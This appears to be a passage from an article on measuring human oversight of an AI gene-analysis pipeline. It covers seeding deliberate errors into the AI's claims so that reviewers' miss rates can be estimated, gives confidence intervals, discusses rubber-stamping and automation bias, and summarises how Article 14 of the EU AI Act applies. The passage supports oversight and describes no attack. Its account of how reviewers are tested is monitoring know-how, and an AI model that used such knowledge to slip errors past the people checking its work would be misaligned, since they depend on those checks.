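Seeded errors let operators measure the miss rate directly, but only if the errors are realistic. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* shows how much work making them realistic can take. The researchers got permission to alter five published neurology papers with different study designs, choosing older ones so that the residents were unlikely to have read them. They put ten deliberate statistical and methodological errors into each paper and kept a list. For the gene pipeline, an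 expert might swap two gene names or remove a table's liver data and then rewrite the conclusion to match.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. If the geneticist catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, she has missed 20 per cent of them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true miss rate runs from about 8 to 42 per cent.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Review time at one hour each |
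|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 20 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 100 hours |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 400 hours |

If a geneticist reviews 12 claims a week and one in ten is a seeded error, it takes about 17 weeks to collect 20 results and more than a year and a half to collect 100. By then, her skills or the pipeline's typical errors may have changed. Five geneticists together could collect 100 results in about 17 weeks, but the group's average could hide one poor reviewer.

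Twenty seeded errors are still enough to detect blatant rubber-stamping. Someone who approves 95 per cent of claims regardless of their content will catch one of the 20 on average, and has only about a 1.6 per cent chance of catching four or more. A geneticist who catches 16 is clearly reading the claims. One who catches four probably isn't choosing at random, but she misses most of the errors, so an hour of her time is worth far less under the deferral rule.

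Seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of errors the operators thought of. A reviewer who is good at spotting swapped gene names may still miss that a whole analysis used the wrong tissue. Operators can check whether the seeded errors are too easy or too hard by comparing them with real errors from audit samples.

Seeding could also reduce rubber-stamping, because it makes errors less rare. If 1 per cent of real claims are wrong and one claim in ten is a seeded error, about 11 per cent of the claims the reviewer reads are wrong. She may become more alert, or just more suspicious. Either way, her catch rate was measured on a queue with seeded errors, so operators shouldn't assume it still holds if they stop seeding. They also need to track false alarms on claims known to be correct, and to remove every seeded claim before another agent builds on it.

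The testing takes about a tenth of her review time, plus the hours someone else spends writing the errors. An occasional batch of 20 may be enough for a pipeline whose claims lead to small follow-up analyses. Operators have a much better reason to test continuously when a claim could lead to a drug trial.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output.

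The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a gene pipeline with no other purpose would normally fall outside Article 14. A general-purpose agent that a laboratory uses for research may not qualify, because research isn't its sole purpose. A version of the pipeline that a hospital uses to choose treatments would not qualify either. Even without the exemption, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

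Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since bad advice misled even clinicians who had training or a direct warning. An operator who wants to show that oversight is effective, whether or not the law requires it, needs to measure its miss rate and false alarm rate.
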